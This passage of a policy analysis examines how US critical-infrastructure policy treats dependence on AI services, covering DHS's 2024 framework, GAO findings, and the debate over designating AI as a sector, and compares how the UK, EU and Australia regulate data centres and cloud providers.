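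Suppose the tool forecasts 900 MW for a hot day, while the utility's older method gives 1,000 MW. The developer should already have tested the model on hot days. If it didn't, the overlap between their roles gives the utility's staff a second chance to catch the error, provided they still run the older method and have time to compare the two.

An outage is harder to plan for because the cloud company and the utility could each expect the other to arrange the backup. DHS recommends that they work together, but their contract has to specify who pays for the spare computers and how quickly the computers must be ready. The chain may also include a software company that built the tool on someone else's model. That company would probably count as an AI developer, yet it might know little about how the model was trained or when it will next change.

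### What the framework implies for modelling

DHS treated AI as a supply chain, which is close to modelling it with the provider nodes and shared layers described earlier. That approach does not require a seventeenth sector. The framework's first three roles could serve as the layers, with one each for cloud companies, developers and the operators that use their models.

The framework does not measure dependence, so an analyst would still have to find out how strong each link is. CISA officials told GAO that the framework addresses the level of impact but not the likelihood of a failure.

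Likelihood, impact and dependence are separate quantities. Suppose the forecasting tool has a 5% chance each year of failing for a day, and the utility would spend an extra $200,000 on electricity that day. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. An assessment that covered only impact would include the $200,000 but not the 5%. The utility's inoperability would be 0 even on the day the tool failed, because its customers would still receive all their electricity.

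DHS requested some of the missing information in its August 2024 template for the next round of sector assessments. It asked the lead agencies to describe risks that cross sectors and to use percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood. Lead agencies could have added a question about how much output each sector would lose after an hour, a day and a month without AI. The answers would have given analysts a first set of coefficients.

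### Voluntary advice, written with industry

A cloud company that ignores the advice on backup plans faces no penalty under the framework, and a small utility may lack the bargaining power to insist on one. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster lists risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight among those requirements.

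Voluntary advice has already proved inadequate for data centres, where FERC ordered binding rules less than a year after NERC sent out its recommendations.

Companies that would have to carry out the advice also helped to shape it. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Homeland Security Secretary, said that industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped make the guidelines practical. He added that all 23 board members at the time supported the recommended practices. That support carries some weight because the board included civil rights groups, although companies and their critics can agree more easily on a non-binding text.

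The best defence of the framework is that DHS could produce it quickly. The board first met in May 2024, and the framework came out about six months later. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and companies were still preparing for the final rules in September 2026. A binding rule on AI could have taken as long, leaving operators to buy AI tools without shared guidance in the meantime.

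Mayorkas expected board members to follow the guidelines and persuade others to do the same. Morrison Foerster thought the guidelines might become an industry standard. There seems to be no public data on how many companies adopted them, so it is hard to tell whether either happened.

GAO's criticism about measurement is harder to answer, because without likelihoods it was difficult to decide which risks to tackle first. CISA officials said that historical data were scarce because the technology was new. That explanation was reasonable in 2024, when few operators had experienced a serious AI failure. The repeated Claude outages of 2026 would now allow at least a rough estimate of how often one major provider fails.

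### After the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This removed the instruction to make the April guidelines mandatory and the requirement for annual risk assessments. The second round of assessments had been due by the end of that month.

On the same day, the acting Homeland Security Secretary dismissed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees. A letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the move "brash and shortsighted" and asked the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint replacements. DHS closed the AI board instead. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended eight bodies effective March 7, including the council through which companies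 and officials had held confidential meetings about infrastructure.

DHS does not appear to have updated the framework or formally withdrawn it. Companies can still use it, since it was always voluntary and did not rely on the executive order for legal force. Mayorkas had predicted that it "will endure". But WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) says DHS intended it as a living document, and the board that helped write it no longer exists. By late 2026 the framework was two years old, and AI agents had become much more capable since its release.

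Work on measuring risk has also slowed. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation and promised better guidance for the lead agencies by March 31, 2025. By February 2026 the target date had moved to March 31, 2027, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open. DHS said it had paused work on the 2024 infrastructure memorandum, NSM-22, while the government reviewed its preparedness policy.

### AI in industrial control systems

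Later US guidance has focused on operators, especially those that use AI near physical equipment. The NSA (2025) announced one such document on December 3, 2025, covering operational technology, meaning the programmable systems that monitor or control equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the document with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries.

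The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists dependence on AI as a risk in its own right. The agencies warn that operators may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, and may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. They also warn that AI can tie actions more closely together, which makes cascading failures more likely. Their advice includes these steps:

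- List every AI component, and everything else that relies on it.
- Ask suppliers where their models run, and whether their products can work without a constant internet connection.
- Keep control over when AI features are on or off.
- Set a level of performance below which the equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.

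The list of AI components is close to what an analyst needs for a dependency map. It would show, for example, that a pump controller uses readings that an AI model has processed. The agencies do not require anyone to make such a list or send it to the government, so an analyst would have to ask each operator for it.

The guidance also helps show where operators are likely to use hosted foundation models. The agencies say that operators typically use older machine learning techniques close to the equipment and large language models in business systems. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. If operators follow this advice, an outage at a model provider should affect paperwork and planning long before it affects physical equipment.

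In one worked example in the guidance, an invented company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company's measures of success all concern how well the plant runs with the AI. An analyst concerned with dependence would add a target for how well the plant must run without the AI, and for how long.

### Planning for isolation while promoting AI

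CISA addressed that question for outside services in general with CI Fortify, an initiative it launched in May 2026. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, CISA tells operators to prepare to disconnect from outside networks during a conflict and continue "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". CISA also tells them to check whether they would need an outside licence server to restore their software.

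A full CI Fortify exercise, though not specifically about AI, would also serve as the test with AI switched off suggested earlier, at least for hosted models. A utility that disconnected would have to manage without its hosted forecasting tool for the whole period.

NIST is working on more specific advice. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. The guide would cover systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually, as well as AI bills of materials. Operators could use it to write the duties in DHS's framework into contracts.

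The White House has meanwhile encouraged operators to use more AI for security. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It also calls for a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. CIO Dive calls the order an about-face on AI security, since Trump had scrapped Biden's requirement that companies submit their safety tests.

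These tools could protect small operators that cannot afford a large security team, but the operators could also come to depend on them. If a water utility relied on a hosted model to spot intruders, an outage of the model would leave the water running but the network less well guarded. If hundreds of utilities used the same model, they would all lose that protection at once.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that operational resilience, or keeping services running, should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The group published the paper in November 2026 after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI against industrial equipment. Manual controls and tested backups would help against those attacks, and would also help an operator whose own AI had stopped working.

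## The dispute over designating AI as critical infrastructure

DHS's 2024 framework did not create an AI sector, but ARI wants the President to create one. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, does not regard AI itself as critical infrastructure. Two former officials, Bob Kolasky and Matt Hayden, expect the government to cover leading AI companies or models eventually, but they see problems with adding a seventeenth sector.

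### How the United States adds a sector

The President decides which sectors exist. The 2021 defence law created a procedure for reviewing the list, which now appears in the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*:

1. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security evaluates the list with CISA's director and the sectors' lead agencies, and recommends any changes to the President.
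2. Within 180 days, the President reviews the recommendations, makes any changes, and sends Congress a report explaining the decision.
3. The government publishes any designation in the Federal Register.

The government has gone through this process once. DHS submitted its review in November 2021, and President Biden reported to Congress almost a year later in the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022). Biden had no critical concerns about the review, but the list stayed the same. Counting from November 2021, the next evaluation was due in November 2026. DHS does not appear to have published it.

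This procedure does not require a president to wait for DHS, and ARI asks the President to designate AI directly, in a national security memorandum. Congress could also create a sector by law. Members introduced bills to make space a sector in both Congresses between 2021 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it is still not one.

Neither the White House nor Congress appears to have taken a formal step towards designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector by early December 2026. AiSeek's *White House message ties infrastructure security to energy, manufacturing and data centers* (2026) summarises a November message that discussed data centres as part of infrastructure policy, but the summary mentions no new sector.

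### What designation brings

A designated sector gets a lead agency and a place in the government's system for sharing threat information. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, an August 2026 article about ARI's proposal, lists other benefits, many of them free: incident response, help staying in operation, security software, and threat intelligence tailored to the company. Designation also affects whom agencies help first when resources are short.

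For a large AI company, the intelligence is probably worth the most, because a company like Google can buy its own security software but not the government's secret warnings about foreign hackers.

Designation does not automatically bring regulation. The Chemical sector is still designated, for example, although Congress let the separate law behind the federal security rules for chemical plants expire in July 2023. Pipelines belong to the Transportation sector, and for years the Transportation Security Administration had the power under a separate law to regulate their security but relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding orders only after a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

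ARI expects designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. CISA (2026) rescheduled public meetings about the law's unfinished rules after DHS went without funding from mid-February to the end of April. In June, Andersen could not say when the agency would finish the rules.

The proposed rules would also cover many AI companies even if AI did not become its own sector. Each company would identify the sector that best fits its work and would have to report if it were large enough. A company the size of OpenAI would probably have to report as part of Information Technology. A new sector would matter more if CISA wrote special criteria that covered smaller AI companies.

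Besides designation, ARI asks Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit the physical, digital and staff security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. It also proposes federal grants for security research. Congress could do both without creating a sector for AI.

### ARI's case and CISA's four criteria

CISA proposed criteria for new sectors in the review that DHS (2021) sent to the President. ARI summarises them as four conditions and argues that AI meets them all.

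*Coherence* means that a sector's assets, systems or networks provide common functions. ARI's version of the AI sector runs from chip factories to the platforms that deliver models to users. These businesses belong to one supply chain but face different problems. A chip factory has to secure rare materials and specialised machines, while a company that hosts models has to keep a service running from minute to minute.

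However, AI meets this criterion about as well as some existing sectors do. Commercial Facilities, for example, covers shops, hotels and places of entertainment, which have even less in common. A narrower sector of model developers and hosts would meet the criterion better.

*Debilitating disruption* means that losing the sector would do severe harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Much of ARI's evidence concerns use or spending, which doesn't show what would happen if the AI stopped working. ARI notes, for example, that AI-related federal contracts rose by almost 150% in a year, to $675 million in August 2023.

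ARI gives a better example from July 2025, when someone slipped harmful instructions into an official release of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The incident shows how widely one flaw in a shared AI tool can spread, although it is hard to know how much damage working instructions would have done.

In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report with Terrence Kelly, says an attack could incapacitate health care, finance and manufacturing at once. The Claude outages of 2026 caused no documented loss of basic services, so they give little support to this claim. They don't rule it out either, because an attack could last longer or corrupt a model's answers without stopping it. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude is the best evidence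 that suddenly losing an AI model could harm national security. For the other sectors, ARI's argument depends on what a much worse failure might do.

*A governance gap* exists if current laws, policies and institutions do not adequately manage the sector's risks. ARI argues that AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their own secrets and customers, but that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". Nobody is responsible for tracking which hospitals, banks and utilities would suffer if one model failed. DHS's AI board might have taken on part of that work, but DHS closed it in 2025.

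The gap is narrower for parts of ARI's sector that already have regulators. FERC and NERC are writing binding rules on how data centres behave during grid disturbances. In finance, a council of federal regulators warned in 2025 that the spread of AI needs monitoring. Each of these bodies considers AI only within its own sector, so the case for a gap is strongest for failures that affect several sectors at once.

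*Benefit from coordination* means that the companies would gain from working with each other and the government. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 study that found strong communities of interest in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. These communities were strongest where companies had good trade associations and faced specific threats. AI fits that pattern fairly well, because a small number of developers all face the threat of model theft.

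Designation does not guarantee cooperation. The Food and Agriculture sector's centre for sharing security information closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. Space companies founded a similar centre in 2019 even though space was not a designated sector. By 2023 only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for checking whether its efforts worked.

CISA may also lack the capacity to take on an AI sector. It has had deep budget cuts and was trying to hire 329 people in June 2026. It would need staff who understand models, and the companies those staff would advise can pay them far more.

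The case for designating AI as critical infrastructure is therefore reasonable on coherence, governance and coordination. It is weakest on debilitating disruption, the only one of the four criteria that also appears in the statutory definition of critical infrastructure.

### Why space and the bioeconomy failed

The 2021 review suggested sectors for space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes) but did not formally recommend either. According to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022), CISA also suggested merging some existing sectors.

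In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a commission created by Congress, called for space to be designated a critical infrastructure sector. According to ARI's summary, it argued that adversaries had already targeted space systems, that other sectors relied on them, that they had unusual technical features, and that much of their ground equipment was abroad. At least the first three reasons have close equivalents in the case for designating AI.

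The White House still kept the old list of critical infrastructure sectors, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). Senior officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already part of so many existing sectors, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough to justify one.

ARI argues that AI avoids both problems. It says agencies already regulated much of the space industry, whereas no comparable authority covers AI's risks. It also says that threats to AI, such as tampering with training data and stealing a trained model, have no parallel in other sectors.

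ARI's claim about distinct threats is persuasive, so the reason for rejecting a bioeconomy sector should not apply to AI. The reason for rejecting a space sector is harder to rebut. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA should lead the AI sector because AI will be "so prevalent across different infrastructure", but officials treated the same kind of prevalence as an argument against a space sector.

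That argument was fairly weak. Energy is a separate sector, even though every sector uses electricity, because power companies are recognisable businesses with common problems. The same is true of companies that develop and host models. However, if the White House applied its reasoning about space to AI as well, it would not make AI a separate sector.

Choosing a lead agency could be just as difficult. Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, recalled that the effort to create a space sector struggled with "trying to find an owner", because every department had to accept the choice. He expects departments to fight over who leads an AI sector, since the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have been prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy. ARI prefers CISA, which already leads eight sectors and works across the government.

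### Andersen's objection

Andersen explained CISA's position at a conference on airport security before ARI published its report. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he says the things that make AI work, including data centres and communications, "are probably critical". He describes AI itself as "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides.

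A rule that excluded services because they depend on other infrastructure would also exclude existing lifelines. A telephone network that loses grid power stops once its batteries and generators run out. Power stations depend on gas and other fuels delivered by pipeline, rail or ship. The government treats communications and electricity as critical because of what depends on them, regardless of what they depend on.

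Andersen's view makes more sense as advice about what to protect. If CISA helps secure the buildings, power supplies and cables, AI services will survive most floods and blackouts, and a separate designation for AI might add little.

But that would not help with failures in which all the equipment works, such as OpenAI's faulty ChatGPT update and the Pentagon's loss of Claude. Preventing or preparing for such failures means working with the company that controls the model. Andersen could still reply that these failures are not yet serious enough to justify a designation, which would be a better objection than the one about where AI comes from.

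### From sectors to "crown jewels"

CISA is also moving away from treating whole sectors as critical. Andersen wants it to focus on the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, which he calls the "crown jewels". His examples include connections to the power grid, communications networks and health care databases.

In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), Andersen says earlier attempts to set priorities did not work well. Under a 2013 executive order, the government told certain companies that an attack on them could be catastrophic, but the designation did not specify which parts of their business mattered. For example, a major bank's bulk payment system is far more important than one of its branches.

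The same is true of AI companies. Anthropic's model once supported classified military work while the public used it to write emails. Under Andersen's approach, CISA could focus on the military service without treating the public chatbot as critical. The approach could also cover AI models themselves, which fits poorly with his claim that only what they run on is critical. If a bank's payment system could not run without a particular model, CISA would have to consider the model too.

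Other experts share his dissatisfaction with broad categories. Kolasky (2025), in *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities*, recommends a more focused, risk-based policy. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that almost anything can now count as critical infrastructure, and that such vague boundaries make the policy unfit for regulating AI. Designation brings no automatic regulation, so the Mercatus objection is mainly to what Congress might add later.

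Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as data centre operators, as critical infrastructure. But he said the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work, so telling an AI sector to copy them would give it little guidance. He also said that each sector still has to find out how it uses AI and what it depends on, which a designation would not do.

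### Using an existing sector

Hayden believes that the government will cover at least frontier models, the most capable ones available, and that it could do so through the Information Technology or Communications sectors. This would avoid the argument over which agency should lead, since DHS already leads both. It would also keep cloud computers and the models they run in one sector, which makes double counting less likely in an analysis of failures.

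The drawback is that AI would compete for attention with every other kind of software and hardware. One solution would be to make AI a subsector. The 2021 law allows subsectors, and election infrastructure is already one within Government Facilities. State officials praised the help that came with this status, including security assessments of polling places and a forum for meeting federal agencies. In March 2025, however, the Trump administration cut off funding for the election information-sharing centre. An AI subsector or a full AI sector could lose its support just as easily.

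### Proposals for a data centre sector

In spring 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on whether AI data centres should become a critical infrastructure sector, ClearanceJobs reported. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it is unclear under the current system which agency should understand the risks, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the US market, so a failure at one of them would be more serious.

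A data centre sector would fit Andersen's view that AI's supporting infrastructure is what matters. It would also be easier to define than ARI's AI sector, because it would consist of physical sites. Several foreign governments already designate data centres as critical infrastructure.

A data centre sector would cover many buildings that run no AI and would leave out the models, along with any flaws in them. It would also need to cover the buildings' suppliers. Matt Wyckhouse, who founded the security company Finite State, told ClearanceJobs that a serious compromise could begin with equipment or software made long before it reached the data centre.

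Others in the security industry doubted that a new label would achieve much by itself. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that Washington tends to label things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them. He argued that the change would be largely ceremonial if CISA lost staff while gaining a sector.

### Cloud computing as a fifth lifeline

In HSToday's *A New Lifeline to Prioritize in Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), Kolasky argues for adding "Cloud Computing and Data Management" to the four lifelines. He does not propose adding AI, though he says its growth has made data more important.

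He argues that technology has changed since DHS wrote the list in 2013. At that time, operators used data management mostly to support their business, but almost all critical infrastructure now needs data to function, and much of that data is in the cloud. He cites a projection that cloud services would make up more than two-thirds of all computing and storage infrastructure by the end of 2026.

Kolasky gives four reasons why the label matters:

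- *Emergency response:* officials would restore cloud services early, let repair crews into closed areas, and waive rules that got in the way of backup arrangements.
- *Planning:* businesses and communities would prepare for a regional loss of cloud services and test their plans in exercises.
- *Reliability:* governments and providers would agree on how much downtime is acceptable and enforce it through contracts, incentives or, if necessary, regulation.
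- *Investment:* money for security and backups would go first to the systems that matter most.

Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. Planning for the loss of AI would be useful even if it never became a lifeline. Restoring AI early is harder to justify, because hospitals and water utilities would need the same electricity and most operators could still work without AI.

Treating the cloud as a lifeline would still help AI services, because many of them run on rented cloud computers, and it would not require deciding whether AI is a sector. Like a data centre sector, it would leave failures in the AI models uncovered.

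### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Whichever option the government chose, companies would need a way to discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had allowed this because it was exempt from a federal law requiring open meetings, but DHS abolished it in March 2025. Oil and gas companies then stopped giving the government the findings of their cybersecurity working group, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

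DHS launched the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four kinds of council, covering the designated sectors, problems that cross sectors, particular industries, and regions. The industry councils could matter most for AI. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms have not fit neatly into any of the 16 sectors. CISA could probably form an industry council for AI companies without waiting for the President to create a sector.

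CISA also has more control than before. Companies used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say on who joins. Hayden said that the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors and quickly call meetings about new threats. If a flaw appeared in a widely used model, CISA could bring the model's developer together with the banks and hospitals that use it.

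Sources disagree about how well ANCHOR-CI protects companies that speak openly. FDD, a think tank, says ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says it leaves out the liability protection that companies valued most. The two may be referring to different protections, since DHS did exempt ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law.

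Liability could be a particular problem for AI. If the few companies that build the strongest models met to discuss when to delay a release or cut off a customer, their lawyers might worry about competition law. The companies might then share little beyond what they had already made public. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on the old system.

### Could designation entrench the largest companies?

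ARI wants the lead agency to coordinate financing, faster permits and emergency powers over industrial production. These measures could help the country build and repair AI infrastructure, but they could also help established companies expand faster than their rivals, especially if those companies sat on the council advising the agency.

Security rules could have a similar effect if their cost did not depend on a company's size. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 10% for one earning $50 million. Exempting small developers would reduce the problem, but a flaw in a small company's widely downloaded model could still affect many users.

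Free government services such as incident response and threat warnings, by contrast, would help a new developer that could not afford a large security team more than they would help Google. Designation without new rules might therefore help small companies, provided that CISA included them.

Much of the criticism concerns regulation, and competition has not been prominent in the debate. In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products, supports immediate designation but says designation should not become a "regulatory hammer". He wants it to provide resources and shared recovery goals without rigid checklists.

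### Could designation make a shutdown harder?

Designation would not legally prevent the government from ordering AI companies to stop their services, but it might give the companies grounds for an exemption. No prominent advocate or critic of designation appears to have made this argument, though something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which infrastructure workers were essential, to help states decide whom to exempt from orders closing workplaces. The guidelines were only advice, but some business leaders cited them as authority to stay open, and labour groups and local officials sometimes disagreed. Several states then wrote the guidelines into their own policies, which gave them legal force there.

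An AI company could use designation in the same way, arguing that a service the government calls critical must keep running. A lead agency might support this argument, since its job would be to keep the sector working. The argument would matter most when officials had to weigh a possible flaw in a model against the definite harm of switching it off. But the pandemic is an imperfect comparison, because state and local authorities decided who was exempt, whereas a federal shutdown order could set its own exemptions.

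Critical status can also bring more government control. In a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order the operators of critical electrical equipment to take specific measures. A similar power over AI would require a separate act of Congress. If Congress passed one, a lead agency with good records of who relied on each model could tell officials whom to warn or exempt.

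## Governments that already designate data centres and cloud providers

In the US dispute, CISA's acting director wants to protect what AI runs on, while ARI wants to designate AI itself. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia already take something close to the CISA director's approach by treating data centres or cloud services as critical. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have designated AI models as critical infrastructure. The table shows what each set of rules specifically covers and whether it could apply to a model developer.

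| Rules | What they single out | Could they cover OpenAI or Anthropic? | What officials learn about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK designation, 2024 | Data centres and the cloud operators that use them | Only if it ran a data centre in Britain | Whatever operators volunteer |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Larger data centres, digital services and individual critical suppliers | Possibly, as a critical supplier | The likely effects of each reported incident |
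| UK critical third parties | Companies whose failure could threaten the financial system | Yes, but the Treasury has not designated either | Which suppliers financial firms rely on |
| EU NIS2 directive | Organisations in 18 sectors, mostly by size | Possibly, as a cloud provider | Who the operators are and what incidents they have |
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Technology companies that many financial firms rely on | Yes, but neither was on the first list | Which contracts support which functions, and how replaceable they are |
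| Australian infrastructure law | Computing assets that handle important data for government or other critical infrastructure | Possibly, for a service built for those customers | Who owns and runs each asset |

### Britain's data centres

On September 12, 2024, the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status for infrastructure whose loss would badly disrupt essential services or harm national security. DSIT (2024), the government's technology department, specified that the designation covers the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An AI model hosted in a British data centre therefore runs on designated infrastructure, but the model itself has no special status.

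Designating data centres as Critical National Infrastructure brought operators help but no new legal duties. Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024) lists a dedicated government team, priority access to security services and a coordinated response in emergencies. Operators did not have to tell anyone which hospitals or banks used their computers.

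The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would impose duties on data centres by making them an "essential service" under existing security regulations. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee their operations. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would apply to sites with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own needs. The definition of a data centre includes its electricity supply, cooling and security systems.

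These thresholds measure a data centre's size rather than how much depends on it. A 1.2 MW data centre that hosts video games would qualify on size alone, but a 0.8 MW one that hosts hospital records would not. The Bill also has the overlap problem described earlier, because a cloud company that owns its buildings could have duties both as a cloud provider and as a data centre operator. Microsoft has asked for an exclusion for this reason.

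Operators would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. They would also have to identify and warn the customers it had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That would produce a list of affected customers, but only after an incident.

### How the British bill might reach AI developers

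A developer is most likely to come under the Bill as a "critical supplier". Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators could designate a company that supplies an essential or digital service if disruption to its supplies would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The developer of a hosted model that ambulance services used to decide which calls to answer first might qualify, but the developer of a note-taking tool that doctors could do without for a week probably would not. It is less clear whether a developer would qualify if it sold its model to a software company and only that company dealt with hospitals.

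Parliament has also debated naming AI more directly. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal meant to find out whether the Bill's digital services include generative AI models. The House of Lords later added a clause on AI agents, which MPs debated on November 24. Miller's *Cyber security*, a commentary for the radio station LBC, describes the clause as letting the government gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The clause would reveal little about who depends on working AI, because an ordinary outage involves no such loss.

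The UK government announced in October that it would consider stronger protection against AI risks, including near-miss reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she added that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services.

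Ministers resisted another amendment, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This could mean that too much now relies on AI, or only that Britain does not control models run abroad. Officials would struggle to prove the first, because they have no full picture of where operators use AI. In December 2026, the technology trade body techUK asked the government to map that use across critical infrastructure in its paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*.

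The Lords are due to consider the Bill again on December 7. Baker McKenzie expects it to take full effect by 2028, after further consultation and regulations (*UK Cyber Security Bill*, 2026).

### Critical third parties in British finance

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the risk from financial firms' reliance on shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). A 2023 law then let the Treasury designate "critical third parties".

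The Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how much essential financial activities rely on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It designates a whole company, as Regulation Tomorrow explains, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system.

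The first four companies came under the rules on July 13, 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Financial institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to manage investments, so its designation shows that a supplier of specialised software can qualify.

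Designated companies must report incidents to regulators and affected firms, and test how they would cope with severe disruption, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They also assess their own compliance every year. Banks that use them must still plan for a failure. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that from 2027, banks and other regulated firms must give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on.

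None of the UK's nine designated critical third parties is mainly an AI developer. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated the largest cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

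Regulators could supervise some AI through cloud companies. For example, Amazon sells access to Claude on its cloud. If regulators considered that service systemic, they could ask Amazon how it would keep Claude running when a data centre failed. But they would have no direct authority over Anthropic if it retired a model or changed how a model behaves.

### Essential entities in the European Union

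The EU's main law on infrastructure security, a 2022 directive called NIS2, covers 18 sectors. Cloud and data centre companies belong to digital infrastructure, one of the 11 most critical sectors. Large organisations in those 11 are generally "essential entities", and most other medium and large organisations covered by the directive are "important entities", which face lighter supervision.

Under the Dutch version of the law, in force since August 2026, ministries can also name an organisation regardless of its size if it is the country's only provider of a service that society or the economy needs, or if its disruption could seriously affect public safety or health. An AI developer with several rivals would not be a sole provider, but it might still qualify on public safety grounds. The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) estimates that the law covers 8,100 organisations,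 plus public bodies.

NIS2 does not list AI models among the services it covers. However, it defines cloud computing broadly enough to include software that a provider runs for its customers, so a regulator could plausibly treat a hosted model as a cloud service. The provider would then have to manage risks to its systems and suppliers and report significant incidents, which for cloud services include complete outages of more than 30 minutes. Anthropic would have had to report Claude's 35-minute outage in February 2026, and regulators would have begun a record of such failures.

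The registers kept under NIS2 record each operator's identity and sector but not its suppliers, so they would not show whom an outage affected. Some are also far from complete. The Austrian chamber of commerce (WKÖ, 2026) estimated on December 4 that about 4,000 companies fall under Austria's new law, of which about 1,300 had registered. The others have until January 4, 2027.

A proposal in the European Parliament would produce more useful information. In November 2026 the two members leading work on the Cloud and AI Development Act suggested that private operators in the 11 most critical sectors should assess which of their cloud workloads are critical to essential services. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, stricter requirements would apply to those activities, not the whole organisation. These assessments would resemble a map of functions,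 although the draft's purpose is to decide how much protection each workload needs from foreign suppliers.

### Australia's data storage or processing sector

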